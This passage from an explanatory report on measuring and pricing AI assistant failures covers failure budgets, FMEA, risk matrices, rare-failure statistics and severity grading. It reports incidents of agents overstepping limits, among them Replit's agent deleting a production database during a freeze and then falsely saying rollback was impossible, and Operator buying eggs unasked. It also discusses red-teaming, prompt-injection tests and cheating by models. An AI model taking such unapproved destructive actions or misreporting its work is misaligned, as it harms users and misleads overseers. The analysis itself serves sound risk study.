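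A ratio also depends on the baseline from which the team measures value. If the shop's help page already delivers $0.15 of value per request, the team might count only what each system adds to that. The values then fall to $0.05 and $0.75, and the ratios become 5 and 7.5, which reverses their order. The net values fall to $0.04 and $0.65 but keep their order.

Under this framework, the shop removes data disclosure from its cost sum, which falls from $60,000 to $40,000, and sets a budget for it of, say, one in a million conversations. The assistant currently discloses data once in 100,000 conversations, so it isn't eligible, whatever it saves elsewhere. Suppose a looser identity check would halve needless refusals, saving $12,000 a month, but raise disclosures from 1 to 1.5 a month. At $20,000 each, the extra disclosures would cost $10,000 a month. The shop would come out $2,000 ahead, but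 the budget rules out the trade.

Even with a budget for disclosures, the shop can't avoid putting a value on them. Suppose that cutting disclosures from one a month to one every ten months would cost $30,000 a month, or about $33,000 for each disclosure prevented. Whether the shop pays this or sets a looser budget to save the money shows whether it thinks preventing a disclosure is worth at least $33,000. The budget fixes that judgement in advance, so that nobody reopens it whenever a profitable exception comes along. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of harms from language models, goes further and suggests zero tolerance for severe failures in critical applications, even if that means not deploying a model there until it has proved safe. For the shop, a budget of zero would mean taking away the assistant's access to customer records.

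A failure rate can also stay within budget on average while being much higher for one group of customers. Disclosures might be very rare overall but fairly common among customers with the same surname. Abbas and colleagues therefore want each budget to hold separately for every affected group. Their paper reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that their scheme helps teams make better decisions. The usefulness of the whole scheme depends on such evidence, although the arguments for net value and against operator-only ledgers do not.

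### Scores from 1 to 10

Early in a project, a team often has neither failure rates nor dollar losses, so it scores failures instead. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest ways to do this. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, traces the method to a 1949 US military procedure and says that Ford brought it into the car industry in the mid-1970s. CSIRO recommends it for assessing AI risks early in development, but warns that the quality of the result is limited by the expertise of the people taking part, and that the method can miss complex system-wide failures. It could miss a failure like the shop's outdated policy page, where every component worked properly.

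*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes a procedure in which a team lists what the system has to do and how each function could fail. The team works out the causes of each failure and its local and system-wide effects. Then it scores how severe the effect is (S), how likely the failure is to occur (O) and how hard it is to detect (D), usually from 1 to 10. The product, S × O × D, is the risk priority number. Finally, the team proposes remedies.

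Ranking failures by risk priority number can put a minor failure ahead of a severe one, as two examples from the start of the report show. A coding agent that deletes a production database might score 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, because everybody notices an outage. Multiplying these scores gives a risk priority number of 40. An unrequested change to a memo might score 3, 5 and 4, which gives 60, so a team working down the list would deal with the memo first.

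Multiplying the scores can mislead because they aren't proportional to the amounts they represent. An occurrence score of 5 might stand for a hundred times as many failures as a score of 2, though the score is only two and a half times as large. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies FMEA to safety checks in radiotherapy, acknowledges that its occurrence and detection scales are "highly non-linear". It notes that an exponential formula is possible, but still multiplies the scores for consistency and convenience.

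The exponential version is easy to work out. Suppose that each step on each scale multiplies the real quantity by the same factor b. The real risk is then proportional to

bˢ × bᴼ × bᴰ = bˢ⁺ᴼ⁺ᴰ

so the team should add the scores. The deletion now gets 14 and the memo edit 12, and if b is 3, the deletion is nine times the greater risk. Real scales are less regular than this, but adding is at least right for a scale whose steps are multiples.

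Very different failures can also get the same number. If the deletion were slightly harder to detect, scoring 3 instead of 2, it would tie with the memo edit at 60. *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment* (Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) lists such ties among the main objections to the risk priority number. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the number with Action Priority tables in their joint handbook. An engineer looks up the combination of the three scores to get a High, Medium or Low priority for action. A table can give extra weight to severity, which a plain product can't. But it doesn't rank the failures within a level, and "High" isn't an amount that a team can compare with the price of a remedy.

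DREAD, a scheme from computer security, averages five scores from 0 to 10, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Securing Educational LLMs* to rate fifty attacks on language models in education. They gave direct prompt injection 5 for damage and 10 for everything else, an average of 9, which counts as critical. Ransomware averaged only 7, with 10 for damage and affected users and 5 for the other three. Because three of the five scores measure how easy an attack is, one that hurt nobody but was trivial to discover, launch and repeat would still average 6, whereas N × p × L would put its cost at zero. DREAD also has no obvious way to score a needless refusal, because no attacker is involved. Zahid and colleagues say that their scores are subjective and that other experts would probably give different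 ones.

### Likelihood and impact on a grid

The most common scoring method is probably the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The healthcare assistant's scores in the last section came from multiplying the two. Suppose the shop divides each axis into five bands, most of them ten times as high as the one below. Likelihood runs from 1 (under 0.01% of conversations) to 5 (over 10%), and impact from 1 (under $1) to 5 (over $1,000).

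| Failure category | Likelihood | Impact | Product | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong policy stated | 3 | 3 | 9 | $12,000 |
| Needless refusal | 4 | 2 | 8 | $24,000 |
| Unauthorised refund | 2 | 4 | 8 | $3,000 |
| Another customer's data disclosed | 1 | 5 | 5 | $20,000 |
| Broken format | 4 | 1 | 4 | $1,000 |

Wrong policy statements rank first, although needless refusals cost twice as much. Unauthorised refunds tie with needless refusals, although they cost an eighth as much. Disclosures rank fourth and would stay there whether each one cost $2,000 or $500,000, because both amounts are in the top band. Adding the scores, which suits tenfold bands, gives 5 for broken formats and 6 for everything else. No category then ranks above a costlier one, but four of the five are tied.

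In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) derived these faults mathematically. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard reverses the order of two fuel-leak hazards. Cox adds that people have to interpret the categories, so two users can give opposite ratings to the same risks.

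Cox's most surprising result is that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose that probability and impact both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and that the matrix rates a hazard "medium" if either value is above 0.5 and "low" if neither is. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and an impact of 0.10 has an expected loss of 0.065, and the matrix rates it medium. A hazard with 0.375 for both has an expected loss of about 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. Every medium hazard in this example has an expected loss below 0.125 and every low one has at least that much, so the matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

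Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, points out that such patterns are quite common because many situations mix frequent small risks with rare large ones. For example, the support assistant's two most common failures cost $6 and $0.50 each, while its rarest costs $20,000. AI products that also combine chat with the power to act will often have this pattern, so a risk matrix is a poor tool for assessing them.

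One threat can receive a lower severity label than another even when the product of its likelihood and impact scores is higher. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to systems built on language models, rated each threat with two common security schemes. Under the OWASP Risk Rating, one threat scored 5.8 for likelihood and 5.8 for impact, a product of about 33, and was labelled Medium. Another scored 6.5 and 3.8, a product of about 24, and was labelled High. The label depends on the bands that the two scores fall into, and 6.5 is just inside the top band for likelihood. The other scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rated the second threat Low.

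For a product team, the review's omission of business impact matters more. Moia and colleagues scored only technical impact, such as the loss of confidential data or of service, because business impact varies from company to company. That was reasonable for a general review, and they describe their scores as references rather than exact measurements. But the refunds, staff time and lost customers in the shop's table are all business impact. A team can take the list of threats from such a review, but it has to work out its own losses.

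The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices. He accepts that a biased or inexperienced user can get misleading ratings from one, but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a well-run workshop and for presenting data. He also objects that Cox's paper has only one table of consequences, a poor one, and no proper descriptions of likelihood. Better descriptions would help people to mean the same thing by "likely", but they wouldn't fix the misranking, since the shop's bands have exact limits and the grid still put disclosures fourth. A grid is useful at a first meeting, where the scores give people an order in which to discuss the failures and show where they disagree. Once the team has even rough rates and losses, it should multiply those instead.

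Coarse levels can also help when a team only needs to decide who should look at a problem. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMEA to sort findings from automatic monitors on an AI system for auditing. It rates severity on four levels and also considers probability and exposure, meaning how widely a failure spreads and how long its effects last. In 220 runs on synthetic documents, fixed rules sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people, which cut the number for human review by a factor of 43. The same monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together obscured the difference. The experiment therefore shows how much the levels can reduce human review, but it can't show that the 243 findings were the costliest.

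## How are failure rates and severity measured?

The rates and losses in the shop's table were invented. A real team can take its rates from test sets, production traffic, user reports or red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. Each of these sources distorts the count of failures in some way.

| Source | Tends to overcount | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Hard cases that someone picked because models fail them | Requests that nobody thought of |
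| Production sample | Harmless outputs that a grader wrongly flags | Rare failures, and conversations the team may not read |
| User reports | Correct answers that customers disliked | Failures that users don't notice or that benefit them |
| Red-teaming | Failures that occur only under attack | Ordinary mistakes on ordinary requests |

### Tests, traffic and complaints

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared hard test prompts with ordinary traffic as predictors of how OpenAI's GPT-5 models would behave after release. For the ordinary traffic, they took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The hard prompts were ones on which earlier models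 had misbehaved. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed traffic predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the hard prompts 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. (The comparison covers only disallowed content, because the hard prompts covered nothing else.)

The size of a failure rate is harder to predict than whether it will rise or fall. Most forecasts from replayed traffic came within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one was too low by a factor of 21. For a form of cheating called calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and much less from changes in what users asked. A shop that replays old chats therefore needs its simulated record lookup and refund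 tool to respond as the real ones do.

Forecasting that the rate won't change takes much less work than replaying traffic and was about as accurate overall. For GPT-5.4, replaying traffic was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8. I'd use last month's rate as a first guess for a small update and replay traffic before a change of model.

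Production samples also omit some traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, traffic from other companies' products, and users who had not agreed to the use of their data. Such a sample would exclude the shop's assistant, so the shop can't use OpenAI's rates as its own.

The shop can collect its own failure data by releasing a change to a few customers first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic and watching error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. At 100,000 conversations a month, that would cover about 170 to 670 conversations. If 4% end in a needless refusal, the shop would expect 7 to 27 needless refusals, enough to notice a large increase. Its chance of seeing a data disclosure would be below 1%.

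Complaints cover all the traffic and take little effort to collect, but they depend on customers noticing a failure and having a reason to report it. A customer wrongly denied a refund may complain, while one who wrongly received a refund probably won't. The team can correct for this by also reading a random sample of conversations. If the team estimates from the sample that there are 300 wrong policy statements a month, and the shop receives 15 complaints about them, each complaint represents about 20 failures. That ratio applies only to wrong policy statements, and it will change if the shop makes complaining easier.

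### Attack success and attack frequency

Red-teaming is good at finding failures that ordinary tests miss. *CART* (2026), a red-teaming system that adapts its prompts, usually found more failures than a replay of the original prompts. The gap was widest when a model had looked almost perfectly safe on the original prompts. But the system chooses what to test, so the paper warns that the share of tests in a category is not an estimate of how common the problem is in the real world.

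The success rate of an attack isn't a failure frequency either. To get one, the team has to multiply by how often attacks come:

Failures a month = N × a × s

where N is the number of conversations, a the share that contain an attack, and s the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose 5% of attempts to talk the support assistant into a refund succeed. If one conversation in 10,000 contains such an attempt, the shop loses a refund this way every two months. If one in 100 does, it loses 50 a month. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes the same distinction about the classifier that checks its coding agent's actions. The classifier missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, and Anthropic says that nobody should take this as the miss rate on real traffic.

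The attack rate is usually less reliable than the success rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and a team's own logs include only the attempts it recognised. The two rates also affect each other, because people repeat attacks that work. If attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. For persistent attackers, the team should count people instead of attempts, and measure how often a person eventually succeeds.

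A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the same attack would probably have worked on an unsafe system. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the team instead records success against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because its grader counts harmless replies as successes, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Kaur therefore wants red teams to report how often their method succeeds against a model known to have the weakness, and to estimate how often it falsely records success against one that doesn't. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each on the last reply, they count as one trial.

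### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Data disclosures are so rare that the shop may test for them and find none. The usual error bars are useless in that case because they are based on the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured failure rate and n is the number of tests. When p is zero, the error bars have zero width, so even a short test with no failures appears to prove that the true rate is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns about this problem.

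A better approach asks how high the true rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If the true rate is p, then n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After a thousand clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 disclosures a month at the shop's volume of 100,000 conversations. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials, or three months of the shop's traffic. Showing that it meets the shop's failure budget of one in a million takes about three million, or two and a half years of traffic. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The shop can't have people read that many conversations, so it needs code that checks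 each opened record against the login.

Small tests provide much more information about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur compares a model that fails at some reference rate with one that fails half as often, and calculates how strongly 520 prompts without a failure favour the better model. If the reference rate is 1%, the result favours the better model by about 14 to 1. If it is one in 100,000, the result hardly distinguishes the two.

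The rule of three also requires independent trials. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. As 720 independent trials, this gives an upper bound of 0.4%. If all ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 trials and the bound is about 4%. Either bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Kaur gives a rough correction for tests built from templates, which is to divide n by

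1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand prompts are worth about 290, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 1%.

### Getting more from fewer trials

Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes even more trials than showing that it is low. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value would take 10 million random samples. Their method needs fewer samples because failures cluster. When they varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, about 82% of one model's failures on one template involved the fraction 2/7. The method learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples those more heavily, and gives each failure a lower weight to compensate.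 In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. However, the failure rates they measured were mostly between 0.1% and 0.01%, higher than the one in 100,000 that "five nines" refers to, and they excluded pairs of model and template that failed too rarely.

The shop could do the same by hand. Suppose 1% of its conversations involve a customer who shares a name with someone else. The team runs 10,000 tests on such cases and sees ten disclosures, a rate of 0.1%. Disclosures of this kind would then occur in 0.1% × 1% = 0.001% of all conversations, or one a month. Finding ten of them by random sampling would have taken about a million conversations.

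Targeted tests can't rule out failures elsewhere, however. If the team also runs 10,000 tests on the other 99% of conversations and sees no failures, the rate there could still be 0.03%, thirty times the figure it has just calculated. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this problem in practice. Its method makes failures more common before sampling them and uses 1,024 labelled outputs. Direct sampling of that many outputs would usually find no failures. When the amplified failures included few of the ones that occur naturally, weighted estimates fell far below the true count, or far above it if a single rare failure dominated the result.

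Failure rates can also be extrapolated from a small test to a larger number of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query produces a bad output, which may be tiny but is rarely zero, instead of only recording whether it did. They put these probabilities on a doubly logarithmic scale, fit a straight line through the ten riskiest queries, and extend it to a larger number of queries. When they predicted the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. This accuracy is useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but too rough for a budget. The method also assumes that live queries resemble the tested ones.

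### Laplace's rule

To calculate an expected cost, the shop needs a single rate. The upper bound is too pessimistic, and zero would price an unseen failure at nothing. Laplace's rule of succession gives a figure in between. After s failures in n trials, the estimated rate is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the true rate stays the same, and that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before the test. Under those assumptions, it gives the average of the rates that remain plausible after the test.

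The last assumption hardly affects the estimate for common failures. If 40 of 1,000 conversations end in a needless refusal, the rule gives 41/1,002, or 4.1% instead of 4%. But the assumption determines the estimate for disclosures. After 1,000 conversations without one, the rule gives 1/1,002, which means about 100 disclosures a month and a cost of $2 million. The assumption is unreasonable because it implies 99-to-1 odds that the assistant discloses data in more than 1% of conversations, and no shop that believed this would launch the product.

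If an earlier version of the assistant disclosed data once in 100,000 conversations, the team can add that disclosure and those conversations to the count instead. The estimate becomes 1/101,000, or about one disclosure a month, at a cost of $19,800. Both estimates use the same clean test, so nearly all of the hundredfold difference between them comes from what the team believed beforehand. The team should record that belief next to the estimate. It should also avoid splitting a category that has had no failures, because Laplace's rule gives each part an estimated failure rate of roughly 1/n, so the total grows with the number of parts.

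### Grading severity

Teams often use a model to grade severity, because people can't read every output. *ERRORQUAKE* (June 2026), the comparison of 21 models from the start of the report, is a large trial of this approach. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to each model and had other models grade the answers in half-point steps on the 0 to 4 scale. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, an answer built around the wrong law scores 3, and a largely made-up answer scores 4. Two models grade each answer, and a third judges it if their scores differ by more than a point.

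Wang describes the severity distribution with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N = a − bm

where N is the number of errors of severity m or higher. If b is 1, each extra point of severity means a tenth as many errors. If b is 0.5, it means about a third as many. For 17 of the 21 models, the number of errors fell more slowly than a simple exponential curve would predict. Among the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b when people did the scoring, against 31 with model graders.

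A different b doesn't necessarily mean more severe errors, however. Wang's own counts, scored by models, include these four:

| Model | Error rate | b | Errors per million at 2 or above | At 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.655 | 69,424 | 4,261 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.122 | 99,975 | 4,260 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.052 | 56,278 | 3,252 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 1.001 | 95,750 | 9,750 |

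DeepSeek and Ministral, the paper's main example, made the same number of errors rated 3 or above. Their b values differ partly because Ministral made more moderate errors. Qwen and Llama have almost the same b, but Llama made three times as many errors rated 3 or above. So models with similar error rates do differ in how many severe errors they make, and a product team should compare those counts directly. The paper also describes differences of an order of magnitude. Between models with similar error rates, the counts differ that much only near the top of the scale, where the gap is based on about ten answers from one model and one from the other.

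Minor errors were a poor predictor of severe ones. Wang fitted the curve to easy questions and used it to predict the number of errors rated 3 or above on hard questions. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number for only 4 of the 21 models, and too low for the other 17. The shop therefore probably can't estimate its number of disclosures from its number of formatting errors.

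The model graders also scored too harshly. In a pilot with 100 answers, they gave a 3 or above to every answer that a human expert did, but the expert agreed with only 22% of their scores in that range. The counts in the table are therefore probably several times too high. This problem grows as failures become rarer. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of the shop's harmless conversations as disclosures, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a month for one real case, so a person has to check the flags before anyone counts them.

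People disagree about severity too. Three expert raters scored 519 answers for Wang. Reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of all three, so a team benefits from having more than one person label the examples it uses to check its grader. *ERRORQUAKE* also left out commercial and reasoning models, so its numbers don't apply to products built on them.

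A model may also rank the severity of errors differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 university students and four models score image descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description contained one error, in either a person's age or gender or the colour or type of their clothing. The students judged gender errors most severe, then colour, age and type of clothing. They scored colour errors 16 points lower than age errors, but GPT-4o scored the two about the same. Only one model, Doubao, reproduced the students' order, and it separated the error types less clearly than they did. The students' order differed from that in an earlier crowdsourced study, so the set-up affects human judgements as well.

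These were small errors in short Chinese sentences, and newer models may do better. But a shop that asks a model "how bad is this?" could get a ranking that neither its staff nor its customers agree with. The scores also measure how bad an error looks, so a wrong return date and a clumsy apology might get the same score even though only the first costs the shop $40. The team will get more useful grades if it describes the consequence each score stands for and checks the grader against cases whose cost staff have already estimated.

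### Severity in real sessions

Anthropic used a scale of this kind on real sessions with its coding agent from May to June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all the source code, scored 10. A second scale, also from 0 to 10, measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Keeping the two scores separate is sensible because deleting a table can do the same damage whether or not the user asked for it, but it is a failure to follow instructions only if the user didn't ask.

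Harm with a severity of 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions where the user approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of sessions where the classifier checked them. Anthropic reports that the rate was lower with the classifier at every severity level it tested.

These percentages can't be used directly in a cost formula, because Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged all the sessions. If the pipeline flags one session in 1,000, then 6.3% of flagged sessions is 0.0063% of all sessions, plus whatever the pipeline missed. The comparison between manual and automatic approval could also mislead if the pipeline flags the two kinds of session at different rates. If it flagged 0.3% of manually approved sessions and 1% of automatically checked ones, serious harm would appear in 0.019% of all manual sessions and 0.024% of all automatic ones, which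 reverses the result. These flagging rates are hypothetical, as Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones.

The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the grader's scores, and it was evaluating its own product shortly before making auto mode the default. The figures are still some of the few on harm in real use, and they make it plausible that automatic checks do better than tired users, but they don't establish how often either one fails.

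### Losses in money

Severity scores still have to be converted into money, and records of real losses are as selective as records of failures. The shop's refund ledger shows exactly what the shop paid but omits money it owed to customers who gave up. The ledger may also include goodwill refunds to people whom the assistant had answered correctly.

Court awards cover only disputes that someone thought worth suing over and that did not settle. The team has to multiply an award by the chance that a failure leads to one, as in Zellinger and Thomson's malpractice example. The result still leaves out the losses of everyone who never sued.

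Surveys of data breach costs can only include companies that discovered a breach and were willing to talk about it. The total usually includes respondents' guesses at how much business they lost. The average cost per breach is too high for the shop, because a breach that exposes thousands of records costs far more than showing one customer another's address. The average cost per record is probably too low, because the shop has to pay for an investigation even when only one record is involved.

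Somebody has checked each insurance claim, but a policy pays nothing below its deductible and usually has a cap. Suppose 100 failures cause 90 losses of $1,000, nine of $20,000 and one of $500,000. The average loss is $7,700. With a deductible of $10,000 and a cap of $250,000, the insurer sees ten claims and pays $34,000 on average. That is more than four times the true average loss, although the insurer has covered less than half of the total. To use claims data, a team needs to know the deductible, the cap and the number of failures that never led to a claim, and the last is the hardest to find out.

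## Which failures cost most in which applications?

A team can compare its own loss estimates with the losses in public incidents, but it can't tell from those incidents how often failures happen. A tribunal can establish what a wrong answer cost a passenger, but it has no reason to count the passengers who got the right answer. Calling one failure category dominant in an application is therefore a judgement based on how the products work and which losses people have documented.

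Agent use is very uneven across applications. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on the company's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. A model classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

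That percentage can understate the risk per task, because a task usually takes many calls. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 33% of 50-call tasks would include at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). The true share of tasks is probably lower, since irreversible actions tend to cluster in certain tasks. But sampling by call gives extra weight to long coding sessions full of file edits, so in a product that mainly sends messages, the share of calls that are irreversible could be much higher than 0.8%.

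### Customer service

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. It linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which didn't allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

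The airline argued it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told the customer. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and saw no reason a customer should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but those courts can still consider its reasoning when an operator tries the same defence.

Compensation could undo this failure, though the customer was out of pocket for about 15 months and had to bring a claim to recover the money. The airline's time on the dispute may well have cost more than the award.

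Wrong policy statements account for most of the documented losses in customer service because support bots mainly answer questions, and a bot that misreads a rule can repeat the error to every customer who asks about it. If 1,000 passengers had relied on the same answer and all had won the same damages, the airline would have owed about C$650,000. Wrong answers can also lose a company business. In April 2025, a support bot for the code editor Cursor told users that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, and some users announced cancellations before the company corrected the answer.

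Needless refusals may cost more in total, as they did in the shop's invented accounts, but they rarely reach a tribunal.

### Coding agents

Coding agents do the most damage when they exceed the scope of their instructions and destroy or expose something other people depend on. Most other coding errors do less damage because tests catch them or version control can restore the earlier code.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. By his public account, he had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a production database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then reported that the deletion couldn't be rolled back, but when Lemkin tried, the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and offered a refund, which cost the company little, but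 Lemkin had still lost time.

The false report about the rollback was a separate failure and could have been the more expensive one. A user who believed it would have started rebuilding a database that was still recoverable. PocketOS, the car rental software company from the start of the report, had a 30-hour outage after a similar deletion. The difference in cost came mostly from how quickly each company got its data back.

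Anthropic keeps an internal log of its coding agent's misbehaviour. In one incident, the agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, it attempted migrations (structural changes) on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager behaviour and does not give their costs.

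The losses would differ even with the same cause. A colleague who still has a copy of a deleted branch can restore it in minutes. The company can revoke an exposed token but can't be certain that nobody copied it first. A migration may do nothing or corrupt every record in the database, and the loss depends on how far it gets and whether there is a recent backup.

The requests behind such incidents are often ordinary. In an example adapted from the log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only their local copies. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

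Avoiding destructive commands and protecting a user's work are different skills, as the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggest:

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The last column comes from long sessions in which an agent has to undo its own changes without touching the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex beats GPT-5.4 Thinking on the first measure but does far worse on the second, so a team that tested only for dangerous commands would have chosen the model more likely to delete a user's edits. Because these sessions were deliberately hard, a score of 0.57 doesn't mean that ordinary users lose their work 43% of the time.

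People also supervise complex work less closely. Anthropic estimates that a person is involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex ones. In its own coding product, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users seem to be watching, since they interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But watching only helps if they have time to step in. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

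### Agents that use a browser or computer

Operator, which OpenAI launched in January 2025, was an agent that used a web browser through screenshots, a cursor and a keyboard. For OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. It found 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. A user could easily have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

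- an email to the wrong recipient
- labels wrongly removed from emails in bulk, which happened twice
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order.

Five serious mistakes in 100 tasks is a small count, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide, from about 2% to 11%. The five mistakes also differ widely in their financial costs. The mistaken food order wastes the price of a meal, while the mistaken reminder could have no consequences or lead to a hospital stay, depending on the drug.

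In most of these failures, the agent did roughly the right kind of thing but got a detail wrong, such as the recipient, the date or the item. That is probably the dominant failure category for this application. A browser agent uses the same buttons as its user, and the last click often commits the user to a shop, an employer or a stranger who has no reason to undo it.

The agent can also make that last click without permission. Two weeks after the launch, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen without asking him, and he paid $31.43, including delivery and fees. Delivered eggs are hard to return, but the loss was small and easy to see.

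OpenAI relied mainly on confirmations to contain such mistakes, and says they cut the risk by about 90%. If that applied evenly to the five serious mistakes, their rate would fall from one in 20 tasks to one in 200, but confirmations probably catch some mistakes more often than others. A user will notice the problem in "Buy eggs for $31.43?" but may well approve a reminder with a plausible but wrong date.

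Later tests show perfect results on payments and little change overall. In the original test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. An update from OpenAI (2025) reports 94% for a newer version, with 100% for financial transactions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91% for Operator's successor and 100% for financial transactions. GPT-5.5 scored 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions. The test changed between reports, as the successor's card lists slightly lower figures for both versions of Operator than their own cards did. An unapproved purchase like Fowler's should therefore have become rare. But these tests measure whether a model asks for confirmation, so they can't replace the count of 13 mistakes, which also covered what the model got wrong.

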